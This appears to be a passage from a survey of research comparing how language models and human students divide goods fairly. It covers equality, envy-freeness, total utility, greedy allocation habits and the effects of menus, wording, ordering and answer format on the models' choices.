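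| Case | People, goods | Smallest gap | Chosen by | Main rival | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | (49, 48) | 70.4% | (49, 53) | 23.2% |
| 2 | 3, 4 | (45, 45, 45) | 26.2% | (47, 48, 43) | 26.2% |
| 4 | 3, 4 | (31, 31, 31) | 16.5% | (32, 33, 32) | 64.4% |
| 5 | 3, 6 | (45, 45, 45) | 9.3% | (52, 48, 51) | 50.0% |
| 6 | 3, 4 | (45, 45, 45) | 32.6% | (48, 60, 52) | 28.1% |

These students disliked inequality, but few of them wanted equality however much people lost by it. In case 1, most threw away a good worth 5 to either person, because giving it to one of them would have widened the gap from 1 to 4. In cases 4, 5 and 6, perfect equality means levelling down, since the rival allocation gives all three people more. Under the gap formula (the total minus λ times the gap), a planner prefers perfect equality to the rival in case 6 if λ is above about 2.1. The threshold is 4 in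 case 4 and 5 in case 5, where a nearly equal allocation, (47, 46, 47), leaves everyone better off than 45 each. In case 5, 8.3% of students found that allocation. The share choosing perfect equality falls as the threshold rises, from 32.6% in case 6 to 16.5% in case 4 and 9.3% in case 5. Part of the drop in case 5 may only reflect difficulty, as six goods and three people allow 4,096 allocations, against 256 in case 6.

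Case 3 isolates envy by including two allocations that give the three people the same utilities, (40, 52, 52), and therefore the same total, minimum and gap, but only one is envy-free. Of the students, 27.8% chose the envy-free allocation and 12.5% chose the other, so envy mattered to some of them when nothing else separated the two. Herreiner and Puppe (2004) had reached a similar view in *Envy Freeness*, based on bargaining experiments in which people used envy-freeness as a secondary criterion when other criteria did not settle the matter.

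The law students were generally more willing than the economics students to pick efficient but less equal allocations. Fehr and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, with economists caring more about efficiency.

### The same problems for four models

Hosseini and Khanna adapted the questionnaire's wording and gave the ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt contained only one problem, whereas the students had received theirs together. The researchers collected 100 answers per model and problem at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets answers vary. The model first answered in free text, usually with an explanation. A second prompt asked it to restate its chosen allocation in a fixed format, because requiring that format from the start can change the answer.

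On every problem, each model's answers differed significantly from those of the students. Case 6 shows the difference most clearly. The values are:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

Each person gets 45 if the planner gives good 4 to person 1, goods 1 and 2 to person 2, and good 3 to person 3. Of the students, 32.6% chose this allocation. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did. The most common answer was (48, 60, 52) for both GPT-4o (43%) and Claude (57%), (48, 20, 97) for Llama (69%), and (48, 40, 52) for Gemini (29%).

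There are good grounds for GPT-4o and Claude's choice of (48, 60, 52), which is envy-free and efficient, satisfies maximin, and gives everyone more than 45. Llama's preferred allocation is harder to defend because it raises the total only from 160 to 165, while person 2 drops from 60 to 20 and person 3 rises to 97. Gemini's preferred allocation discards good 2, which would have given person 2 another 20 without leaving anyone else with less.

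In case 2, (45, 45, 45) is easier to justify, because no other allocation gives the worst-off person more. Claude still chose (47, 48, 43) in 77% of its answers, and GPT-4o also chose it most often, in 29%. The most common choice for Llama (62%) and Gemini (36%) was (47, 93, 20), which has the largest total. Only 9% of the students chose it.

Some of these alternatives to equality leave only small gaps between people, so Hosseini and Khanna changed the values in case 2 to make equality more attractive. In the new version a planner could give everyone 50, but the total was largest at (60, 125, 20). GPT-4o chose equality in 10 answers out of 100, Claude in 6, Gemini in 3 and Llama in none. Claude chose (60, 75, 35) in 86 answers. Llama chose (60, 125, 20) in 66, even though it gives the best-off person 105 more than the worst-off.

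### How people and models ranked the principles

To compare principles across all ten problems, Hosseini and Khanna grouped the answers by the exact set of properties each had. In the ranking below, "efficient" means Pareto efficient with none of the other properties, and "envy-free" means envy-free only. Allocations with the largest total are always Pareto efficient.

| Rank | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
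|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perfectly equal, 12.4% | efficient, 20.4% | efficient, 14.9% | largest total, 30.8% | envy-free, 19.0% |
| 2 | envy-free, 9.9% | largest total, 11.2% | envy-free and efficient, 14.8% | efficient, 26.0% | efficient, 16.8% |
| 3 | envy-free, maximin and efficient, 9.0% | envy-free, maximin and efficient, 9.9% | envy-free, 12.9% | envy-free and maximin, 7.2% | largest total, 11.6% |
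| 4 | efficient, 8.8% | envy-free and efficient, 9.0% | largest total, 8.1% | envy-free and efficient, 6.6% | envy-free and maximin, 5.7% |
| 5 | equitable and envy-free, 7.0% | envy-free, maximin and largest total, 7.9% | envy-free and maximin, 7.7% | equitable and envy-free, 6.4% | equitable and envy-free, 5.1% |

Perfect equality on its own ranks first for people and is not in the top five for any model. But it accounts for only 12.4% of human answers, too few to conclude that people as a group follow an equality principle. The ranking also depends on which problems the questionnaire included.

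In the next table, each answer counts toward every property it had, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| | Largest total | Pareto efficient | Envy-free | Maximin | Equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 68.7% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 71.0% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
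| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 39.7% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |

Comparing columns within a row can mislead. Case 5 has 28 envy-free allocations but only one perfectly equal one, so a planner could easily choose an envy-free allocation without caring about envy. It is safer to compare rows within a column, because people and models faced the same options. People chose equitable allocations about four times as often as any model. When the models did choose an equitable allocation, it was usually also envy-free, as in case 1, where all four models tended to throw away the low-value good, as the students did.

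GPT-4o was closest to the students overall, and almost matched them on maximin. It was also closer to them than three other OpenAI models that Hosseini and Khanna tried. GPT-4-Turbo chose the largest total more often than GPT-4o did, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 more often gave allocations that were neither fair nor efficient by any of the definitions. Such allocations made up 27.9% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, against 14–15% for people and the other three main models, which partly explains Gemini's low figures in most columns.

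### Dividing goods and money

In most of the ten problems, a planner can achieve equality only by wasting something. Case 7 is different because the planner also has 5 units of money to distribute, each worth one unit of utility to anyone.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number, the utilities are 45, 40 and 45. Giving all the money, which is worth 5, to person 2 brings everyone to 45, for a total of 135. A planner who wants the largest total instead gives goods 1 and 3 to person 3 and good 2 to person 2. This raises the total to 140, including the money, but person 1 gets no goods. Even if person 1 gets all the money, the utilities are 5, 40 and 95.

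The equal allocation here has a total only 5 below the largest possible and wastes nothing, and maximin and Nash welfare also select it. Its one defect is that person 3 would rather have good 1, which is worth 50 to them. A planner can remove this envy by giving the money to person 3 instead, which results in (45, 40, 50).

| Case 7 | Perfectly equal | Envy-free and efficient | Efficient only | Largest total | Other |
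|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.1% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 60% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 4% | 26% | 14% | 54% |

More than half the students found the equal division, but the models hardly ever did. Few of the models' answers had the largest total either. Most of GPT-4o's, Claude's and Llama's answers were efficient but satisfied no other principle. Efficiency is easy to achieve in this problem, because once each person has their own-numbered good, any division of all the money is efficient. For example, splitting the money evenly gives utilities of roughly (46.7, 41.7, 46.7). The total is the same as with 45 each, so a planner who chose this split gave up equality without raising total utility.

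In case 8, which adds 7 units of money to a version of case 6, 18.8% of students produced a perfectly equal division, but none of the 400 model answers did. 77% of GPT-4o's answers and 66% of Claude's were envy-free. Hosseini and Khanna point out that one way of assigning the goods stays envy-free under most divisions of the money, so the models may have reached envy-free divisions by accident.

The researchers also wrote four new problems with two people, two goods and 50 units of money. Each has exactly one allocation that is perfectly equal and envy-free and has the largest total value, so a planner does not have to choose between these aims. In one problem, both people value one good at 60 and the other at 40. The planner should give 15 units to whoever gets the better good and 35 to the other person, for 75 each. Claude, Llama and Gemini tended to split the money evenly, which gives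 85 and 65 and leaves the full 20-unit gap between the goods.

Only GPT-4o found the ideal allocation in a large share of its answers to these four problems. Claude and Llama mostly maximized only the total, which any full payout of the money does once the right people have the goods. Gemini often avoided envy by discarding some of the money. Equality would not have lowered the total, so a preference for efficiency cannot explain why these three models missed it. They may not have treated money as a means of compensation, or they may have failed to work out the amounts.

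### Handing out goods one at a time

The one-at-a-time procedure in the models' written explanations may account for much of this. Hosseini and Khanna call this procedure *greedy*, meaning the planner makes the choice that looks best at each step and does not revise it later.

The result depends on whether the planner works person by person or good by good. In case 6, a planner who works person by person gives each person their favourite good: good 1 to person 1 (worth 48), good 3 to person 2 (worth 40) and good 4 to person 3 (worth 52). Nobody envies anyone at this point, because each person has the good they like best. If the planner discards the remaining good, good 2, the result is (48, 40, 52), Gemini's most common answer. If the planner gives it to person 2, who values it most, the result is (48, 60, 52), the most common answer from GPT-4o and Claude.

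A planner who gives each good to the person who values it most gives good 1 to person 1, good 2 to person 2, and goods 3 and 4 to person 3, who values both slightly more than the others do. The result, (48, 20, 97), has the largest total and is Llama's most common choice.

Neither version leads to 45 each. In that allocation, person 1's favourite goes to person 2, who values it at only 25 instead of 48. Person 2's favourite goes to person 3, and person 3's goes to person 1. Each step looks like a mistake until the planner adds up the final bundles. Nobody receives their favourite good in the perfectly equal allocations in cases 2, 4 and 5 either. A planner who wanted people to have their favourites would therefore avoid equality in all four cases, even with no view about inequality. This weakens the conclusion that the models tolerate inequality, because they may just be matching people with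 their favourites.

The procedure is also easy to get wrong. Hosseini and Khanna print an answer from GPT-4o to case 2, in which three people value four goods at (5, 47, 45, 3), (45, 5, 48, 2) and (23, 25, 32, 20). The answer named its method as "Max-Min Fair Allocation". It gave good 2 to person 1, good 3 to person 2 and good 4, worth 20, to person 3. The last good was then supposed to go to the person with the lowest total so far, but GPT-4o gave it to person 1, who already had 47. The final totals were (52, 48, 20). Giving the last good to person 3, as the rule required, would have produced (47, 48, 43), which is envy-free and efficient.

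A model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer. In case 6, however, the greedy procedure accounts for the most common answer from all four models, and no single principle in the tables above does. Two results in later sections also suggest that the models missed the equal allocation partly because they had trouble finding it. GPT-4o and Claude usually picked it when it was on a menu, and all four models often failed to produce it even when the prompt asked for equal utilities. The greedy procedure explains less about case 7, where the equal division gives two of the three people their favourite good and only the money remains to be allocated.

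### Random and real problems on a larger scale

Ten handmade problems can't show how models behave in general. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on randomly generated problems and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a fair-division website. They asked each model to divide the goods "fairly" without defining the word.

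The random problems had two to ten people and up to five goods per person. The standard size was five people and 15 goods. Cookson and colleagues first drew a market value for each good and then drew each person's values around it, so people mostly wanted the same things. They also let the total value of the goods differ from person to person. In the standard setting, one person might value all 15 goods together at 450 and another at 1,050. They averaged over 200 problems for each combination of settings.

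The task was stricter than Hosseini and Khanna's in two ways. The model had to give every good to somebody, so it could not avoid envy by discarding one. It also had to reply with only the allocation and no written reasoning.

Cookson and colleagues measured how close each allocation came to satisfying a principle. For total utility, the score is the total as a share of the largest possible total. In the earlier example of Ruth and Karl, (45, 65) scores 110/120, or about 92%. For envy-freeness up to one good, the score is the largest α between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of people i and j,

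vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α · vᵢ(Aⱼ without one good)

where the good removed is the one in j's bundle that i values most. If someone values their own bundle at 30 and another person's at 80, and the best good in that other bundle is worth 20 to them, the score for that pair is 30/60, or 50%. The allocation's overall score is that of its worst pair.

As a benchmark, the researchers ran Spliddit's own algorithm, which maximises Nash welfare. These are the average scores:

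| | Envy-free up to one good | Envy-free | Proportional | Total utility | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 20% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 22% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 12% | 94% | 99% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 67% | 81% | 86% | 100% |

When asked to be fair, all three models produced more total utility than the Nash algorithm, by 6 to 8 percentage points of the largest possible total, but left some people with far less than others. The models scored 36% or lower on envy-freeness up to one good, compared with 100% for the algorithm. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the models prioritized collective welfare over fairness.

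The strongest evidence for this comes from the problems in which people's values had unequal sums. The wider the researchers made these differences, the more the two aims conflicted, because raising the total means giving nearly everything to the person with the biggest numbers. The total fell under the Nash algorithm, which ignores the scale of each person's numbers. The models kept the total high, but their envy score fell sharply. In effect, they treated one person's numbers as directly comparable with another's.

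### How the results change with size

Adding people made the models' allocations less fair, while the totals stayed high. The Nash algorithm's allocations remained envy-free up to one good, but their total dropped. With more people, one person's values are more likely to be much lower than another's, so fairness and a high total conflict more as the task gets harder.

Adding goods had a different effect. With five people and five goods, the models often gave each person one good, even when this lowered the total. Fairness scores fell steeply with ten goods and changed little with more than ten. This pattern suggests that the models applied a "one each" rule and had no equally simple rule to use when the numbers didn't match, because complexity alone should have kept lowering fairness as more goods were added.

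The models were considerably fairer on the Spliddit problems than on comparable random ones. In the Spliddit problems, each person's values add up to 1,000, and more than 99% of the problems have at most five people and 15 goods. The models did worse even on random problems with equal sums, so equal sums don't fully explain the difference. For someone who wants help dividing an inheritance, the Spliddit figures are probably more relevant.

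### Round-robin and the 2025 draft

Models could have limited envy with a simple algorithm called *round-robin*, in which people take turns picking their favourite of the remaining goods. If Ruth goes first, she takes good 1, Karl takes good 2, and Ruth takes good 3, which gives (80, 40). If Karl goes first, the result is (45, 65). Whatever the order, the allocation is envy-free up to one good. Round-robin is itself a greedy procedure, but because people take turns, no one can collect good after good just by valuing each slightly more than the others do.

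Cookson and colleagues plot only the Nash algorithm in the main published text. They discuss the round-robin comparison in a 2025 draft, *Don’t Try This at Home*, which used different random problems. For these, they drew each value independently as a whole number from 0 to 10, and they focused on problems with five goods per person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a higher total value than round-robin but more envy, which could reflect a preference for total value. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than round-robin on envy, Nash welfare and total value. No preference among these aims could explain that, because letting people take turns would have served each of them better.

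The main conclusion also differs between the two versions. In the draft, it was that models were not ready to divide goods in the real world and got worse quickly as problems grew. In the published version, it is that they favour collective welfare. The change in the random problems explains much of this difference. When people's values are independent, most goods have someone who especially wants them, so one allocation can have both a nearly maximal total value and little envy. The Nash algorithm achieved both in the draft, so the models' shortfall looked like poor performance. What the models sacrifice becomes visible only when people want the same goods and some assign them higher values, because a planner then has to give up some total value or accept more envy.

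One small experiment in the draft removes the difficulty of searching. A planner divides two goods between two people. Person 1 values each good at 1, and person 2 values each at x, which runs from 1 to 10. The planner can give each person one good, or give both to person 2, which produces a larger total value when x is above 1. Cookson and colleagues asked each model 50 times per value of x. The table shows how often each model gave one good to each person.

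| Value of x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 54% | 68% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude and Gemini gave person 1 nothing as soon as person 2's values were clearly higher, and GPT-4o did so more often as the difference grew. Any of these models could surely have found the "one each" allocation here, so these results are better evidence of a preference than those on large problems. But the preference was not purely for the highest total. When one person valued each good at 5 and the other at 10, GPT-4o gave them one each in 98% of its answers and Claude in 60%, though Gemini never did. The prompt said that a higher score meant a greater desire for the good, so a score of 1 out of 10 may have suggested that person 1 hardly wanted anything. A score of 5 does not suggest this,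 which may be why GPT-4o and Claude shared much more often.

Hosseini and Khanna found envy-free allocations in a quarter to a half of the models' answers, while Cookson and colleagues found a great deal of envy. Both results could come from the same habit of giving each good to whoever values it most. In the Bonn problems, people's favourites often differ, each person's values add up to the same total, and the planner can discard a leftover good, so this habit often gives each person a favourite and avoids envy. In the random problems, people want the same goods and the planner must hand out all of them, so the habit leaves some people with very little.

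### Newer models on related tasks

Newer models are much better at arithmetic and search than these. A current model could check all 256 allocations in case 6 before answering, so if it still did not choose the allocation that gives 45 each, the greedy procedure would be a less plausible explanation. Two papers from 2026 examine newer models on related tasks. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) is about judging whether a given share is fair, which a later section covers.

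The other study is closer to planning. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The people in their problems rank the objects instead of valuing them in numbers, so there are no totals or gaps in value to compare. In the simplest task, a planner must give each person at most one object so that the result is Pareto efficient. In others, people trade objects they already own, or two groups are matched with each other. Standard algorithms solve all of these tasks quickly.

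The models' accuracy on such tasks still fell rapidly as the number of people and objects grew from 10 to 100 or more, even when a solution was certain to exist. As in GPT-4o's "Max-Min" answer, the models often appeared to aim for a property and then chose an outcome that lacked it, even when they only had to pick from a list. Letting them write and run code helped, but mostly because they could then try every possibility in small problems.

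One error resembles the older models' habit of matching people with their favourite goods. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models only a person's ranking of single objects and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking often doesn't settle this, since one bundle may contain the best object and the other many good ones. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best object, even when it held only that object and the other held 20. A planner who judges bundles this way will think that someone who gets their favourite good has done well, however much the others receive.

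## How menus, wording and layout change the division

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often didn't pick the allocation they had proposed as fair from a short list, even when the list included it. When Hosseini and Khanna asked them to compose a fair division, they rarely proposed perfect equality, but both models usually picked the equal allocation when asked which of four or five ready-made ones was fairest.

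### Picking from a short list

The test used the Ruth and Karl problem and cases 2, 5, 6 and 7 from the Bonn questionnaire. For the Bonn cases, the options were the students' most common answers. The prompt stayed almost the same, apart from the request to choose from a list. Each option listed who got which goods but not what the bundles were worth, so the models still had to add up the values.

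GPT-4o picked perfect equality in more than 60% of its answers to each problem. Claude picked it more than 70% of the time on every problem except case 7, the one with money. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked it in less than 2% of its answers overall, and Llama 3 70B in less than 1%.

The options still included the allocations the models had proposed most often. In case 6, GPT-4o and Claude had most often proposed (48, 60, 52), and only one of their 200 combined answers had been 45 each. When choosing from the list, both models picked 45 each more than 80% of the time. Hosseini and Khanna do not report shuffling the options, but a habit of picking the first one can't fully explain the results, because the equal allocation came second in the prompt they print for case 2.

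Hosseini and Khanna take these choices as a sign that the two models are closer to human values when they select an allocation from a list than when they compose one. In some problems, however, the models chose equal splits far more often than the students did. In case 5, only 9.3% of students chose 45 each, while half chose (52, 48, 51), which gives all three people more. GPT-4o and Claude were offered both options and picked 45 each more than 80% of the time. For Ruth and Karl, they mostly picked (35, 35), although the list included (45, 65) and (45, 40), which give both people more. This is levelling down, and these choices score highest under the gap formula (the total minus λ times the gap) only if λ is above 3 for Ruth and Karl and above 5 in case 5. The students composed their answers, so they too might have chosen differently from a list.

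Gemini looks utilitarian when a menu makes the search for an allocation easier. In all five problems, it most often picked the option with the largest total. The answers it composed itself were harder to interpret, because more than a quarter of them met none of the definitions of fairness or efficiency.

### Larger gaps between recipients

The gaps in most of these options were small, so Hosseini and Khanna also tried larger ones. This made little difference when models composed the divisions themselves. In the new version of case 2 described in the previous section, few answers were equal despite the larger gaps. In a new version of case 4, only one of 400 answers gave everyone 40, although the planner could have done so.

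That isn't surprising, because the planner could also reach (65, 55, 55), which has the largest total and the highest minimum. The models' handling of the fourth good is more informative. If each of the first three goods goes to the person who values it most, the utilities are (65, 55, 45), and the fourth good is worth 10 to anyone. Giving it to the third person halves the gap between the highest and lowest utilities without making anyone worse off. GPT-4o did this in 53 of 100 answers, Claude in 29, and Gemini and Llama in one each. Gemini threw the good away in 80 answers and Claude in 57.

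Lists with larger gaps produced the same split between models as the first lists. For case 2, the researchers offered five unequal allocations:

| Option | Gap | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 25) | 20 | 89% | 73% | 0% | 4% |
| (48, 45, 25) | 23 | 11% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| (47, 48, 20) | 28 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| (52, 48, 20) | 32 | 0% | 6% | 7% | 11% |
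| (92, 45, 20) | 72 | 0% | 14% | 93% | 73% |

The first two options are the same except that the second gives person 1 an extra good worth 3, which the first throws away. The second has a larger total, and maximin ranks the two equally. A planner has a reason to prefer the first only if it treats person 1's gain as a drawback, which under the gap formula means a λ above 1. GPT-4o and Claude's preference for the first is therefore some evidence of aversion to inequality itself, as opposed to concern for the worst-off. But it would also fit a simpler rule, which is to give each person exactly one good and, between the two options that do so, pick the one with the higher minimum.

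The preference was weaker on a similar list for case 7. GPT-4o picked (35, 35, 45), the option with the smallest gap, in 53% of its answers and (30, 40, 50) in 46%. Claude picked the smallest gap in 43%. No single λ fits GPT-4o's answers to both lists. The smallest-gap option's advantage over its main rival is 3λ − 3 on the case 2 list and 10λ − 5 on the case 7 list. For any λ above 1, the advantage is larger in case 7, so GPT-4o should have picked the smallest gap more reliably there. In (30, 40, 50), two of the three people get their favourite good and the third gets all the money, which may be why it was chosen so often.

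### Why would a list make equality more popular?

One explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude would choose equal allocations if they could find them. Another is that a short list makes the equal allocation stand out and so changes what the models treat as fair.

The models had trouble finding equal allocations. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for an allocation that everyone values equally, GPT-4o produced a perfectly equal one in 16 of 100 answers for Ruth and Karl, and in only 3 for case 5. Claude did so in 12 and 0 answers, respectively. Both models usually picked these allocations when a list included them.

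But difficulty can't fully explain Claude's behaviour. The draft by Cookson and colleagues includes a problem with two people and two goods that required no search. When person 1 valued each good at 1 and person 2 valued each at 3 or more, Claude never gave them one good each, although that would have left a smaller gap between them.

The evidence on step-by-step prompting is mixed. Hosseini and Khanna first showed the models a worked example, a small problem with its fair or efficient allocations listed. For cases 2 and 6, this example was the problem of Ruth and Karl, with an explanation of which principles each of four allocations satisfied and which it failed. For case 7, it was a similar problem that included money. The models then had to propose a fair division for the case, without a list of options.

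| Perfectly equal answers after the worked example | Case 2 | Case 6 | Case 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 3% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the example, GPT-4o's figures rose significantly in cases 2 and 7, and Claude's did in case 2. In both cases, the equal allocation also gives the worst-off person as much as possible. In case 6 it doesn't, and the example had no significant effect on equality there. Naming equality as a criterion was therefore not enough to reproduce the result from the lists. The example explained how to check an allocation but not how to search for one, so the models may still have failed to find the equal allocation in case 6.

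In another test, Hosseini and Khanna kept the list but added each option's utilities and the principles it satisfied, so the models no longer had to work these out. GPT-4o and Claude often switched away from the equal allocation, which a model with a settled preference for equality should not have done. Each model's most common choice satisfied maximin in four of the five problems. The equal allocation satisfies maximin only in cases 2 and 7, so both models must have switched to a different option in at least two of the other three. In all three, the maximin option gives everyone more than the equal one. Perhaps GPT-4o and Claude had chosen equality earlier because they had not calculated that another option would leave everyone better off.

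Hosseini and Khanna suspect instead that the models reacted to words such as "maximin" and "equitable" in the explanations. Llama's answers support this suspicion, because its most common choice switched to the equal allocation in four of the five problems, while GPT-4o and Claude moved in the opposite direction.

The researchers also told the models what share of students had chosen each allocation. GPT-4o then picked equality significantly less often in case 5, where few students had chosen it. This could be imitation, but imitation doesn't explain Claude's answers. In cases 2 and 6, Claude's most common choice moved away from equality, even though equality was the students' joint favourite in case 2 and their sole favourite in case 6.

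A difference in the prompt may explain Claude's switch. The version that Hosseini and Khanna print lists the students' choices "for your reference" but no longer includes an instruction to pick one, so Claude may have gone back to composing its own division. If so, it did this even though the prompt included the equal allocation, which counts against the idea that it preferred equality but couldn't work out how to achieve it.

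These tests suggest that difficulty explains part of the reversal, but neither model had a stable preference for equality. A cleaner experiment would vary the length of the list and the information on it separately. For Ruth and Karl, researchers could list either five allocations or all 27, in random order, with or without the utilities. If the models mainly had trouble finding the equal allocation, they should pick it from both lists when the utilities are printed. If a short list makes it conspicuous, they should pick it much less often from the list of 27. If they overlook the utility lost by choosing equality, printing the utilities should make them pick it less often from both lists.

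### The same problem in a different order

Some changes to a prompt don't alter the allocation problem. Calling Ruth person 2 instead of person 1 doesn't affect what she values, and every principle in the first section leads to the same division whatever order the people and goods are listed in. If a model's answer changes anyway, the difference can't reflect a view about fairness.

Hosseini and Khanna rearranged the goods, the people or both in cases 2 and 6 and asked the models to compose a division. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave the division it originally favoured.

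| | Case 2: goods | Case 2: people | Case 2: both | Case 6: goods | Case 6: people | Case 6: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +23 | −2 | +18 | −3 | −2 | +19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −19 | −73 | −1 | −1 | −20 | −18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7 | −17 | −21 | +21 | +1 | +15 |
| Llama 3 70B | −51 | −15 | −13 | −6 | −16 | −64 |

The largest change was in Claude's answers to case 2. It chose (47, 48, 43) in 77% of them originally, 4% with the people in a different order, and 76% with both the people and the goods rearranged. GPT-4o was the only model whose most common answer stayed the same throughout.

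The order of the two people changed the division even in a trivial problem. The draft by Cookson and colleagues reports results for two people and two goods, using every pair of values from 1 to 10. When person 1 valued each good at 3 and person 2 valued each at 5, Gemini never gave them one each in 50 attempts, but it did so every time when the values were swapped. Claude gave each person one good in 12% of its answers when the values were 2 and 3, and in 92% when they were 3 and 2. Results from a single ordering are therefore a poor basis for judging how much inequality either model accepts.

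### Layout and answer format

Changing how the values are listed also leaves the allocation problem the same. Cookson and colleagues normally listed each person's values for all the goods on one line, but in another version they listed everyone's values for each good on one line. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed in the published experiments. Claude and Gemini produced slightly higher total utility and lower scores on envy-freeness up to one good. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the second layout makes it easier to see who values each good most. Total utility was already above 90% of the maximum on average, so it had little room to rise.

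In the 2025 draft, Claude and Gemini instead became slightly fairer on envy under the second layout. The published paper's introduction repeats this finding, although its results section reports lower scores. The difference could arise because the two versions used different sets of random problems. Giving each good to whoever values it most causes more envy when people want the same goods, as they mostly did in the published version.

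The required answer format had a larger effect. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for a fixed format in the first prompt instead of a second one, the most common allocation changed in 3 of the 10 Bonn problems for GPT-4o, 5 for Llama, 6 for Gemini and 7 for Claude. Answers also became more uniform, but not more robust. With the fixed format, Gemini gave the same allocation in 99 of 100 answers to case 5, but in only 7 after the researchers shuffled the goods.

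Hosseini and Khanna asked models to fill in a form with one blank per good, naming who should receive it. With the form, several models were more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most, or to throw it away if everyone valued it equally little. The researchers think the form may turn the task into finding the best recipient for each good.

The larger study by Cookson and colleagues used a similar form and told the models to give no reasoning. The form may partly explain their finding that models favour total utility over fairness, but it can't fully explain it, since most of the models also favoured efficiency when they answered freely.

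### Siblings, machines and the word "fair"

Other changes alter the decision itself, at least slightly, and a sensible planner might respond to them. In their draft, Cookson and colleagues described the same numbers as objects for people, as heirlooms for siblings after their father's death, and as machines for teams in an engineering firm. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each had nearly the same scores for envy and total utility in all three versions, except that Claude and Gemini left slightly less envy among the siblings.

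It is unclear whether this stability is desirable. The numbers measured how much each sibling wanted an item in the heirloom version, and how much a machine would help a team's daily work in the machine version. An engineering firm has an obvious reason to put each machine where it is most useful, even if one team ends up with nearly all of them, but a family has less reason to leave one child with almost nothing because a sibling gave higher scores. Cookson and colleagues point out that they gave only a brief description and that a fuller one might change the answers. For example, a model might put more weight on fairness if it knew that the siblings had a history of rivalry.

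Changing the stated goal had a much clearer effect. For Ruth and Karl and for cases 2, 3 and 7, Hosseini and Khanna asked for an allocation that was "acceptable by all", for the "most desirable" one, or for just "an allocation", instead of the fairest one. All three wordings led models to choose the largest total more often, although the evidence for Claude was weaker with "acceptable by all". With "most desirable" and "an allocation", every model's most common answer in the three problems without money was the allocation with the largest total, which is (80, 40) for Ruth and Karl.

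So asking for fairness moved the models away from the largest total. The result for "acceptable by all" is odd, because Karl could reasonably object to getting half as much as Ruth. A planner who took that objection seriously would have moved towards equality or envy-freeness.

### Newer models and money

Format still matters for newer models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families on written requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. Names in the requests suggested the writer's race and gender.

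The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. Ranking one person higher pushes someone else down, whereas a high rating takes nothing from anyone else. That difference doesn't explain why a name should help in one task and hurt in the other.

When the models divided money among requests that were identical except for the names, they mostly split it equally. When Lukk mixed requests about different situations, arranged so that the effect of the names could still be estimated, the average difference between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Equal splits are most common when the claims are obviously equal, which is similar to the effect of the short lists. Both differences are small compared with the effect of the stated cause of a person's need, such as a layoff or drinking. Changing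 the cause gives the planner new information about the claim, so a different division does not by itself show inconsistency.

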